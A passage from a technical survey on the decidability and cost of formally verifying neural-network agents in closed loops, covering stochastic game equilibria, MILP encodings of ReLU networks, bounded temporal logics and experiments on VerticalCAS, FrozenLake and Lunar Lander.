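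Agent 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the gap on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap's run from the next cell's run. Suppose the machine's head is on a cell and has to move right. Agent 1 must play the correct instruction in that cell's run to avoid the error state. It must therefore play the same instruction in the gap's run, where agent 2 has to repeat it to avoid an error. Agent 2 must therefore also play it in the next cell's run, which puts the head there. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. The coalition can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. The strategies are simple to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to what the agents cannot see.

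When chance is involved and the agents share one reward, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. Each agent acts on its own observations, and we ask whether some joint policy earns an expected total reward above a target. Without a time limit, this question is undecidable even for one agent. For an agent that observes nothing, choosing actions is like choosing a string of letters for one of the probabilistic automata in Bollig's proof.

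With a limit of T steps, the problem is decidable but hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents if T is smaller than the number of states. Under the same condition, it is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view and solvable in polynomial time for one agent that sees everything.

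The hardness proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which we must decide whether we can fill an n-by-n grid with square tiles of several types, given rules about which types may be neighbours. In the corresponding decision process, the environment draws two positions in the grid at random, one bit at a time, and shows one position to each agent. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position or forbidden neighbours for adjacent positions, or if they put the wrong tile in the top left corner. Since neither agent knows what the other has seen, they can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same complete and valid tiling.

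For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, the draw takes 40 steps, as many as the longest countdown in VerticalCAS. An agent may see any of 1,048,576 positions in those steps, and its policy has to specify a tile for each. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem, and that any algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

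### What restores decidability without a step limit

One remedy is to limit the agents' memory. The table shows what Ummels and Wojtczak found for their question about equilibria with given payoffs.

| Strategies allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No memory, no randomising | NP-complete |
| No memory, randomising allowed | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Memory of a fixed size | in NP without randomising, in PSPACE with it |
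| Any finite memory | undecidable (14 players) |
| Any strategy | not even semi-decidable (10 players) |

Restricting memory rules out some good equilibria. In one three-player example, player 0 can win only by remembering which of the other two deviated and punishing that player. The restriction can also weaken the meaning of "equilibrium". When Hyland and colleagues bound the memory, players may deviate only to other strategies within the bound, so an agent with more memory might still gain by deviating.

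Bounding memory also helps when agents have only partial views. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, use a probabilistic version of ATL in which each strategy is an automaton with a limited number of states. This is more general than remembering the last few observations, since two memory states are enough to remember forever that an alarm once went off. They also allow for errors in the model's probabilities, which are usually estimated from data. In their example, two companies share a river, and each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality rises or falls with probability 1/2 each. With an allowed error of 0.05, a strategy must work for every probability between 0.45 and 0.55.

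For such errors, Berthon and colleagues place the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which lies between NP and PSPACE and covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" This result assumes that the coalition does not randomise. They defend the memory bound partly on the practical ground that real agents have limited memory. That seems right to me for a fixed controller, but less convincing for an opponent whose memory limit is unknown.

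Another remedy is to let the agents see more. If every agent sees the whole state, we can find the states from which a coalition can avoid errors forever. We start with all the error-free states and repeatedly remove those from which the coalition cannot force the next state to be among the ones that remain. This process stops after finitely many rounds. *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves decidability under a weaker condition called hierarchical observation, where we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next. This excludes agents that each see something the other doesn't, like the two in the tape construction. Full observation does not help with the equilibrium question, because the players in the ten-player game already see everything. Yan and colleagues also assume full observation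 in their aircraft game and leave partial observation to future work.

In the turn-based games above, full observation is enough for decidability when two players have directly opposed interests. If the goal is to reach certain vertices, both players have optimal strategies that need no memory, and deciding whether one of them can win with at least a given probability is in both NP and coNP. But this model doesn't fit two pilots who both want to avoid a collision.

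Removing chance or making the players indifferent to exact probabilities can also make these questions decidable. According to Hyland and colleagues, their question is decidable for any number of players if the game is deterministic. However, payoffs can also act as counters. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25), Brice shows that the question about equilibria with given payoffs is undecidable in energy games, where moves add to or drain a player's store of energy. Brice also shows that the same question is NP-complete in stochastic games if all players are extremely averse to risk or extremely drawn to it. Such players consider only the worst or best possible outcome, so the undecidability proof can no longer store counters in their probabilities of winning.

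### Whether an equilibrium exists at all

Another reason Yan and colleagues gave in 2022 for choosing a finite horizon was that it was an open problem whether infinite-horizon Nash equilibria exist in concurrent stochastic games. The answer depends on whether we want exact or approximate equilibria.

Exact equilibria do not always exist when players move simultaneously. In a well-known example, a runner hiding behind a wall wants to get home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws. The runner loses by running in the same round that the opponent throws, or by never getting home. If the opponent throws while the runner is hiding, the runner gets home safely.

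Suppose the runner runs with probability *p* in every round. The opponent's best reply is to throw immediately, so the runner wins with probability 1 − *p*. As long as *p* is above 0, a smaller *p* is better for the runner, but if *p* = 0, the opponent waits forever and the runner never gets home. So the runner has no best strategy, and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

If the runner must get home within K rounds, the problem disappears. In equilibrium, the runner runs in the first round with probability 1/(K + 1) and wins with probability K/(K + 1), which is 1/2 for one round and 10/11 for ten. As K grows, this strategy approaches "never run", the worst strategy in the endless game. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) shows that, with three players, it is undecidable whether an endless game of this kind has an exact equilibrium,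 even if the only randomness comes from the players' own choices.

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. The game between the runner and the opponent has one for every ε > 0, but nobody knows whether every finite game with simultaneous moves and any number of players does too. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the question as open even when each player only wants to reach certain states.

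For long-run average payoffs, game theorists usually set a stronger condition. The strategies must form an approximate equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite game, with payoffs that stay close to fixed values. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) calls the existence of such strategies in every finite stochastic game a foundational open problem. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that they exist for two players. His result requires finitely many states, so it does not directly cover two aircraft with continuously varying altitudes. Other proofs cover games in which players move one at a time, and three-player absorbing games, which have only one state that play can leave. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) adds another class of absorbing games.

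The situation is similar in games where each player only decides when to stop. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that approximate equilibria exist for three players. For more than three, the proof requires every stage to bring new random information in which no single outcome has positive probability. The difficulty comes from the infinite horizon, since backward induction solves the finite case.

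Discounting removes the difficulty for finite games, because distant stages then have little effect on the payoffs, so a small change in strategy changes them only slightly. A fixed-point theorem then shows that there is an exact equilibrium in which each strategy depends only on the current state. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) extends this kind of result to countably infinite state spaces, with constraints on the players' costs.

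In the turn-based games that Ummels and Wojtczak studied, an exact equilibrium always exists, but whether one exists with given payoffs is undecidable. So proving that approximate equilibria always exist would not make that question decidable.

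## How to check a property over K steps

Fixing K removes the unlimited tape, counters and memory that the undecidability proofs rely on. A run of K steps has K + 1 states. We can treat every number in those states as an unknown, write down the equations that connect each state to the next, and search for a solution in which the property fails. The agents' networks are fixed here, so only the starting state and the environment's actions can vary, such as how hard a pilot pulls up.

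Akintunde and colleagues write these equations as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints on unknowns, some of which are real numbers and others whole numbers. A solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint or shows that there are none.

### From a network to linear constraints

Most of a step is linear already. The weighted sums inside a network are linear equations, and so are the aircraft's equations of motion once we know the accelerations. The ReLU unit x = max(0, z) is not linear. Suppose we know that z lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. We then add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

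x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u·δ,  x ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the inequality x ≤ z − l·(1 − δ) becomes x ≤ z. Together with x ≥ z this gives x = z, and z cannot be negative because x ≥ 0. If δ is 0, the inequality x ≤ u·δ becomes x ≤ 0, so x = 0, and z cannot be positive because x ≥ z. For example, let l = −2, u = 3 and z = 1.5. Setting δ = 0 would require x to be at most 0 and at least 1.5, so the only solution is δ = 1 and x = 1.5. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues use a shorter condition that amounts to x = δ·z, but it is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns.

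Binary variables also select the network for the previous advisory, the advisory with the highest score, and the pilot's acceleration at each step. In the 2021 model of VerticalCAS, where only one aircraft carries the system, each of the nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 units and therefore needs up to 100 binary variables. For some advisories, the pilot may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but Akintunde and colleagues allow only g/4, 7g/24 and g/3.

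These constraints link the state at one second to the state at the next. To cover K seconds, we copy them K times with fresh variables, using each copy's final state as the next copy's starting state. Then we add the constraints on the initial state and the negation of the property. If the property is "after K steps, the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet", its negation is −100 ≤ h ≤ 100 for the last state.

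Any solution is a counterexample that specifies a starting state, the advisory and acceleration for each second, and an unsafe final state. If there is no solution, the property holds from every permitted starting state, even though there are infinitely many of them.

MILP solvers accept non-strict inequalities (≤) but not strict ones (<). Akintunde and colleagues allow only strict inequalities in properties so that their negations contain only non-strict ones. Hosseini and colleagues instead have the solver maximise the relevant quantity, then compare the maximum with the limit.

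### Why the bounded question is decidable

For a fixed K, the property is decidable because the program is finite. Hosseini and colleagues show that the constraints for the state after t steps have at most t + 1 times as many variables as those for a single step. If the program for K steps has *n* binary variables, an algorithm can try all 2ⁿ settings. Each setting leaves a finite list of linear inequalities over the real numbers, and textbook methods decide whether it has a solution.

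This algorithm is useful only for the proof because it has too many settings to try. Ten steps of VerticalCAS involve 1,000 ReLU units, even counting only one network per step, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰¹. Practical solvers rule out most settings without trying them.

The argument applies to any number of agents. Each additional agent adds its own constraints to every copy, and an agent with memory also adds variables for its hidden state. An agent that sees only part of the environment needs only a piecewise-linear rule for what it observes. Wind that can take any value in an interval adds one real variable per step.

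Hosseini and colleagues prove decidability for all of bounded linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe a single run using "next", "and", "or" and "not". These operators can also express bounded versions of the other temporal operators. For example, "the aircraft level off within 3 steps" means that they are level after one, two or three steps. Because "next" can be moved inside "and", "or" and "not", every such formula reduces to a combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this linear inequality holds".

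The proof has a gap where it infers that a combination of formulas is decidable because its parts are. In every run, an aircraft is either climbing after one second or not. But it may be climbing in some runs and not in others, so checking each half separately over all runs does not settle whether the whole formula holds. We can close the gap by encoding the negation of the whole formula in one program, with a binary variable for each "or".

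### How the cost depends on the property

Checking bounded safety, meaning that every state in the first K steps is safe, is coNP-complete. It is already hard for K = 1, because deciding whether some input drives a network's output into a given region is NP-complete. If the system is unsafe, some bad run has numbers with polynomially many digits, and this run is a certificate for the answer "no". The certificate lists K states, so the result assumes that K is not exponentially larger than the rest of the input. This fits the jump from NP to NEXPTIME that Bournez and colleagues found for reachability when the input gives K in binary.

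Some properties concern the whole tree of possible runs. Akintunde and colleagues express them in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), where formulas can require something to hold after k steps in every run or in at least one run. These formulas can be nested. For example, "whatever the pilot does in the first second, some acceleration in the next second leads to a safe state" nests a condition on at least one second move inside a condition on every first move.

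To refute this property, we need a first move after which every second move leads to an unsafe state. The solver can pick the first move, but the program must contain a separate copy of the constraints for every second move. Suppose the environment has *b* possible moves at each step. If we have to follow all of them for *k* steps, the size of the program grows in proportion to k·bᵏ. If we only have to find one bad run, it grows in proportion to k·b. With three moves and ten steps, k·bᵏ is 590,490 and k·b is 30.

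Checking that every run is safe takes less computation than checking that some run is safe, because one unsafe run refutes the first claim, while refuting the second requires showing that every run is unsafe.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem for bounded CTL in general is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. The upper bound follows from the exponential size of the program. They prove the lower bound by reducing from the problem of deciding the truth of statements such as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂, both (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) are true", which holds because setting x₁ to true satisfies both parts for every x₂.

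In this construction, the state of the loop holds one number for each variable, initially −1 for "not yet set". At each step, the network points to the first unset variable and the environment sets it to 0 or 1. Once all the variables are set, the network counts the true clauses. The example holds if and only if some first choice leads to a count of 2 for every second choice. This condition is a bounded CTL property.

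The problem's complexity lies somewhere between the two bounds. With a single starting state, the problem is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can explore the tree of runs one branch at a time using polynomial memory. Any difficulty beyond PSPACE must therefore come from allowing a region of starting states.

### Using bounds to help the solver

The inequalities for a ReLU unit need the bounds *l* and *u*, and tighter bounds make the program easier to solve. A typical solver begins by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. If this relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a δ, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats.

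Loose bounds weaken the relaxed program, so the solver has to split more cases before it can rule out a violation. For example, when z = 0, the unit's true output is 0, but the relaxed inequalities allow outputs up to 0.5 with l = −1 and u = 1, and up to 5 with l = −10 and u = 10, both at δ = 0.5.

The simplest way to get bounds is to propagate intervals through the network. If we know the range of every input, we can calculate a range for each weighted sum, then for each unit, and so on. This is fast, and it is sound because the intervals contain every value that can occur, though they usually contain other values as well.

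Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network. At every step it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂),  y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  z_new = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z_old),

where *z* is the output and starts at 0. We want to prove that *z* is at most 2 after three steps.

The value of y₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and y₂ from 0 to 2. The interval method therefore allows y₁ − y₂ to be as high as 1, which would need y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. The upper bound on *z* then rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3 at step 3. Since 3 is more than 2, the method cannot prove the property.

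In fact, *z* stays at 0. We get y₁ = 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but then y₂ is also 1. In general, y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, because this sum is never negative. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise it is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is positive, so nothing is added to *z*. The intervals don't capture how y₁ and y₂ are related, and the loop feeds the resulting error back into the network at every step.

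A MILP keeps the connection, because both equations refer to the same x₁ and x₂, so it proves the property. The intervals still help by showing that x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the unit for y₂ is always on and we can replace it with the linear equation y₂ = x₁ + x₂. Over three steps, this reduces the number of binary variables from nine to six. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. Their tool first tries to prove a property with bounds alone, and uses the MILP only if that fails.

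### One program or many

The program described so far leaves every choice to the solver. Akintunde and colleagues compare it with a method that creates a separate program for each sequence of moves by the environment. Ten steps with three possible moves at each give up to 59,049 programs, but each program is smaller and has tighter bounds because the move at every step is fixed. Several processors can solve them in parallel, and the search stops as soon as one finds a solution. Often the bounds alone rule out a violation. For example, if they place a quantity between −116 and −112 and a violation needs at least −100, the tool discards the program without running the solver.

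The tested version of the split method searches only for single bad runs, so it does not handle properties that can only be refuted by following every move. Both methods ran on a desktop computer with the commercial solver Gurobi and a limit of one hour per check.

The first test was FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a frozen lake of three by three tiles, two of which are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves either in the direction it chose or in one of the two directions at right angles to it. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained by trial and error, chooses the direction. The researchers checked whether the agent always avoids the holes for k steps, and whether it also always reaches the goal at step k.

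The agent avoided the holes in every run of up to ten steps, but it was not guaranteed to reach the goal at any given step. The single program took 241 seconds to prove safety for six steps and 3,476 seconds for eight, and it ran out of time at nine. The split method took 10 seconds for eight steps and 111 seconds for ten.

The difference comes from the bounds. The agent starts on a known tile, so once we fix the sequence of slips, we know its exact position at every step. But the single program must allow for all three slips at once. If the agent is in the centre and chooses to go down, it may end up on the tile below, to the left or to the right. The program stores a position as nine numbers, one per tile, with a 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. The bounds allow the numbers for those three tiles to be anything from 0 to 1, and they get looser as they pass through the network.

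The split method discarded every program using bounds alone, so it proved safety without calling the solver. Its running time roughly tripled with each extra step because the number of sequences tripled. For a lake with only nine tiles, though, we could check safety over any number of steps without either method, by running the network once on each tile and listing every tile the agent can ever reach.

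VerticalCAS is a better test because altitude and climb rate vary continuously. The equipped aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. The two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The property is that the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet after exactly k steps, so each k requires a separate check.

Akintunde and colleagues repeated the checks for twelve initial climb rates between −19.5 and −43.5 feet per second. At −19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays safe for all ten seconds. When it starts with a faster descent, it spends some time within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude and then recovers.

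With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation at step 3. The networks advise a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute in each of the three seconds, and the pilot responds with the gentlest acceleration, g/4 (8.05 feet per second squared).

| Second | Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft (feet) | Climb rate (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 |
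| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 |

The aircraft misses the limit by a little over two feet. With the same advisories and an acceleration of g/3, the gap after three seconds would have been about 110 feet. The violation is mild because the aircraft is already climbing and 22 seconds remain before horizontal separation is lost. It still counts as a failure because the property does not depend on the remaining time.

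In these experiments the single program was usually faster. The table gives times in seconds.

| Check | Single program | Split, one process | Split, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 8 steps | 3,476 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| FrozenLake, 10 steps | over 3,600 | 111 | 113 |
| VerticalCAS from −19.5, 10 steps | 0.5 | 170 | 172 |
| VerticalCAS from −40, 8 steps | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| VerticalCAS from −40, 9 steps | 122 | 464 | 256 |
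| VerticalCAS from −40, 10 steps | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |

For a start at −19.5, the bounds remain tight after ten steps, so the single program is easy to solve, while the split method must generate a huge number of programs. Starts near −40 are much harder, probably because they lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. From −40, two extra steps made the single program about 1,800 times slower to solve.

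The time depends on more than K. From −39, the single program took 228 seconds for nine steps but 68 seconds for ten. From −43.5, no method finished ten steps within the hour. The horizon and the size of the networks are therefore not enough to predict how long a check will take, so it makes sense to try both methods.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network's output depends on its whole history of inputs, which makes the encoding larger. In 2019, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues unrolled the network, replacing it with an ordinary network that contains a copy of the recurrent layers for each past step and so grows with every step. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoid unrolling in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. They give the hidden state its own variables at each step and define them in terms of the previous hidden state, so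 later steps reuse what the program already contains. The 2025 method of Hosseini and colleagues adds the interval bounds and adaptive splitting.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags in unpredictable wind. A network with two recurrent layers of 32 units controls its engines. The property is that the craft tilts by less than a given angle after t steps. These are the times each method took, in seconds, for an angle of π/30 (6 degrees) and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

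| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | With bounds and splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The largest gain came from dropping the unrolling. At five steps, the 2023 encoding was already 111 times faster than the 2019 one. In the 2025 method, bounds alone settled the first three steps almost instantly, and the solver handled the remaining steps. Hosseini and colleagues say this method is around ten times faster than the 2023 one at larger time steps, but their figures for ten steps show that it is 3.5 to 4 times faster, depending on the angle.

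They also tested systems of two and four agents that have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent has a recurrent network with two layers of eight units. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine.

One result of this test cannot be right as printed. Hosseini and colleagues checked two properties of the first agent. The first is that it reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at one for t steps. The second is that, from each of the first t steps, it is at a landmark at some point within the next t steps. They report that the first property holds and the second fails. But the first implies the second, because the window in which the agent stays at a landmark overlaps every window in which the second property requires it to be at one. The two formulas were presumably swapped.

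### Where a finite horizon is not enough

Besides a fixed K, the MILP encoding requires every part of the loop to be piecewise linear. For properties that follow every move, it also requires a finite number of moves. The finiteness requirement is why the pilot in VerticalCAS has three possible accelerations instead of a continuous range, so a proof for those three does not automatically cover the values between them. For plain safety, we could instead make the acceleration a real variable between g/4 and g/3.

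Questions outside these limits may still be decidable by other means. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for every" and "there is". K steps of a loop with ReLU networks and polynomial equations of motion can be written in this language, even if the pilot can choose any acceleration in a range. However, the general algorithm needs far more computation than a MILP solver.

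Many networks use smooth units instead of ReLU units. A common one is the sigmoid, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps into the range from −1 to 1. Both involve the exponential function, and nobody knows whether Tarski's result still holds when we add that function to the language. This is Tarski's exponential function problem, mentioned above in connection with Bollig's work.

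Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) linked this problem to verification in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They consider a single pass through a network, so the difficulty arises even without a loop. One direction of their proof is straightforward. We can replace y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), so an algorithm for arithmetic with the exponential function would also verify sigmoid networks.

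For the other direction, Isac and colleagues show that questions about networks can express arithmetic with the exponential function. Their networks may also use a unit called NLReLU, which computes ln(max(0, x) + 1). For any x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of 0.5. A verification question can include the inverse functions by requiring a number *a* with sigmoid(a) = x. Logarithms then make it possible to express multiplication, because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b) for positive numbers. An algorithm that verified all such networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

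The second direction relies on NLReLU, which is much less common than the other units. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough, but we don't know whether it is necessary. Isac and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

The environment can cause a similar problem. According to Isac and colleagues, arithmetic with the exponential function, the sine and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable. Sines are common in equations of motion. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in their test environments with piecewise-linear approximations, which can be made as precise as desired. But a proof about the approximation covers the original system only if the constraints leave room for the approximation error.

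The usual workaround is to accept answers with a small tolerance δ (unrelated to the binary variable above). Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define a procedure that always stops with one of two answers: the constraints have no solution, or a slightly loosened version of them has one. For instance, "equals 0" might be loosened to "lies between −δ and δ". They prove that such procedures exist for a wide class of functions, including exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations, as long as every variable has a finite range.

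This tolerance suits safety checks because it can only cause false alarms. The constraints describe a violation, so "no solution" is still an exact proof of safety. In the VerticalCAS counterexample, the gap after two seconds is a safe 100.1 feet, but with δ = 0.1 the procedure could still report a possible violation at that step. A smaller δ would remove this alarm, but no fixed δ removes all of them.

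The loosening also applies to the equations inside the network and to every step of the loop. If each step doubles a small deviation, ten steps multiply it by about a thousand, so a longer horizon may need a smaller δ to avoid false alarms.

The method works in practice. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver based on it that produces proofs other software can check. Allowing a tolerance also reduces the complexity. Isac and colleagues cite a result that it is NP-complete to decide, up to a given error, whether the output of a sigmoid or ReLU network can reach a given value. There has been little progress on exact answers. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) states that all decision procedures for arithmetic with functions such as the exponential are incomplete, except in very restricted cases.

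Even the MILP method is exact only in theory. Akintunde and colleagues used ordinary double-precision numbers, and by default Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 10⁻⁶. Large constants can magnify such errors, although a millionth of a foot doesn't itself matter to an aircraft. Suppose the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as 0 for a ReLU unit that should be off, with u = 1,000. The inequality x ≤ u·δ then lets the unit output 0.001, and later layers and steps may amplify this. Tight bounds reduce the problem because they keep *u* small.

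We can easily check a counterexample by running the real networks from the same starting state with the same accelerations and seeing whether the violation occurs. If the solver finds no solution, there is no run to replay. An engineer can add a margin by proving, for example, that the gap always exceeds 101 feet when only 100 feet are required, but rounding errors inside the solver could still hide a larger violation.

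## How to check what a group of agents can force within K steps

With two pilots, we want to check whether the ownship's pilot can keep the aircraft apart whatever the intruder's pilot does. The earlier checks, which test whether a property holds in every run or in at least one, are less useful here. Requiring safety in every run includes runs in which the ownship's pilot chooses badly, and requiring it in only one run assumes that the intruder's pilot helps.

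Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed ATL for questions like this (*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, 2002). The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ G safe means "the ownship has a strategy that keeps the state safe forever, whatever the others do". The double brackets name the coalition, and G stands for "always". If the coalition includes everyone, even the environment, the formula means that some run is safe, and if the coalition is empty, it means that every run is safe.

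Alur and colleagues give the example of a multiprocessor computer. An earlier specification required that a processor can always eventually access a memory cell if all the processors cooperate. ATL can express the stronger requirement that the processor can do so no matter what the other processors do.

Since unbounded reachability is undecidable for networks in a loop, Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded version. The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X⁵ safe means "the ownship can bring about a safe state at step 5". It does not cover steps 1 to 4, though a longer formula can cover them too. A companion formula, intX⁵ safe, means that the intruder cannot prevent a safe state at step 5, which is a weaker claim.

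### Two steps by hand

Suppose an automated car starts 30 metres behind another car. Each second, each car drives either 10 or 20 metres, and both choose at the same moment. Can the follower ensure that the gap after two seconds is between 20 and 30 metres?

The follower can do this if it drives 20 metres first. If the leader drives 10, the gap shrinks to 20, and the follower should then drive 10. If the leader drives 20, the gap stays at 30, and the follower should drive 20 again. Either way, the final gap is 20 or 30 metres. No fixed plan would work, because driving 20 and then 10 can leave a gap of 40 metres, and driving 20 twice can leave a gap of 10. The follower needs a first choice such that, for every choice by the leader, there is a second choice that works against everything the leader might do next.

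With a starting gap of 25 metres, the follower can no longer ensure this. The leader has an answer to everything:

| Follower drives | Leader drives | Gap | Follower drives | Leader drives | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 20 | 45 |

The cars still move simultaneously, but the follower's choice has to work against every choice by the leader, so we can treat the leader as if it saw that choice first. The companion formula reverses this order. The follower sees the leader's choice each second, so it can copy it and keep the gap at 25 metres. The leader therefore cannot prevent a good gap from 25 metres, even though the follower cannot ensure one.

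There are 16 possible runs over two seconds. A strategy for the follower consists of three decisions, one for the first second and one for the next second after each of the leader's two possible actions, so there are 2³ = 8 strategies. The number of strategies rises to 128 over three seconds and about two billion over five.

### From choices to constraints

In the model of Akintunde and colleagues, each agent has a private state and a percept, which a ReLU network outputs. Explicit rules list the actions the agent may take for each combination of state and percept. In the two-aircraft system, a pilot's private state is the climb rate and the percept is the last advisory. If the climb rate already complies with the advisory, the pilot doesn't accelerate. Otherwise, the pilot may choose among accelerations that suit the advisory.

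As in the previous section, the solver looks for a counterexample, which here is a starting state together with an answer to each choice the coalition could make, like the table above. The MILP encodes the coalition's choices as a conjunction. It contains a separate copy of the next state for each choice, and the constraints on all the copies must hold at once. For each copy, the answer is encoded as a disjunction, with one binary variable per possible answer, and exactly one of these variables must be 1.

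For the two cars, this gives two copies of the state after one second and four after two seconds, and the solver must choose an answer for each of the six. If we allow any starting gap from 20 to 30 metres, the solver can find the counterexample that starts at 25. If there were no solution, the follower could ensure a good gap from every permitted start.

With two choices per agent, five steps need 62 copies. In the two-aircraft system, each copy contains at least one 315-unit ReLU network per aircraft, for a total of about 39,000 units.

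The split method creates a separate program for each complete set of answers. Two steps need six answers with two options each, which makes 64 programs. Three steps need 14 answers and 16,384 programs, and four steps need about a billion. The companion formula creates only 8 programs for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four, because the opponent has to commit before seeing the coalition's choice.

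Checking bounded ATL is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the same bounds as for bounded CTL. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether every property that fails also fails from some starting state with polynomially many digits. If so, the problem is PSPACE-complete. More agents also require more computation, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every step.

### What the pilots are assumed to know

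In this model, an agent's strategy depends only on its current private state and percept. A pilot, for example, knows the climb rate and the last advisory but not the other aircraft's altitude, and remembers nothing else.

In effect, though, the pilots know much more than they can observe. A strategy gives a set of allowed actions, and the formula only requires that some action in the set works in each state of the whole system. A pilot may therefore climb in one state and descend in another even if both look the same from the cockpit. Remembering the past would not help the coalition, because the current state and the number of remaining steps already determine what it can force.

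This makes a "yes" optimistic. It means that a good acceleration exists at every point, but the pilot may not have the information to pick it. A "no" is more reliable, since a pilot with less information could not do better. Dima and Ţiplea proved undecidability under the stricter rule that an agent must act the same way whenever things look the same to it.

The method also requires feedforward networks, and the methods of Hosseini and colleagues for recurrent ones do not cover what a coalition can force.

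### The two-aircraft experiment

Akintunde and colleagues tested both formulas on the two-aircraft version of VerticalCAS, with at most two accelerations per pilot in each second. At the start, the ownship is descending at 5 feet per second, the intruder is climbing at 5 feet per second, and they have 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The intruder's initial altitude relative to the ownship is −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet, plus or minus 2 feet.

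All of these starts are already unsafe by the 100-foot criterion, so we need to check whether the aircraft can get far enough apart in time. For the shortest horizons, we can sometimes do this without analyzing the networks. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 feet per second squared, so aircraft that start about 10 feet apart are at most 12 + 20 + 46.8 = 78.8 feet apart after two seconds, even if both pilots accelerate apart as hard as they can. Both formulas are therefore false for those starts at the two-second horizon, whatever advisories the networks issue.

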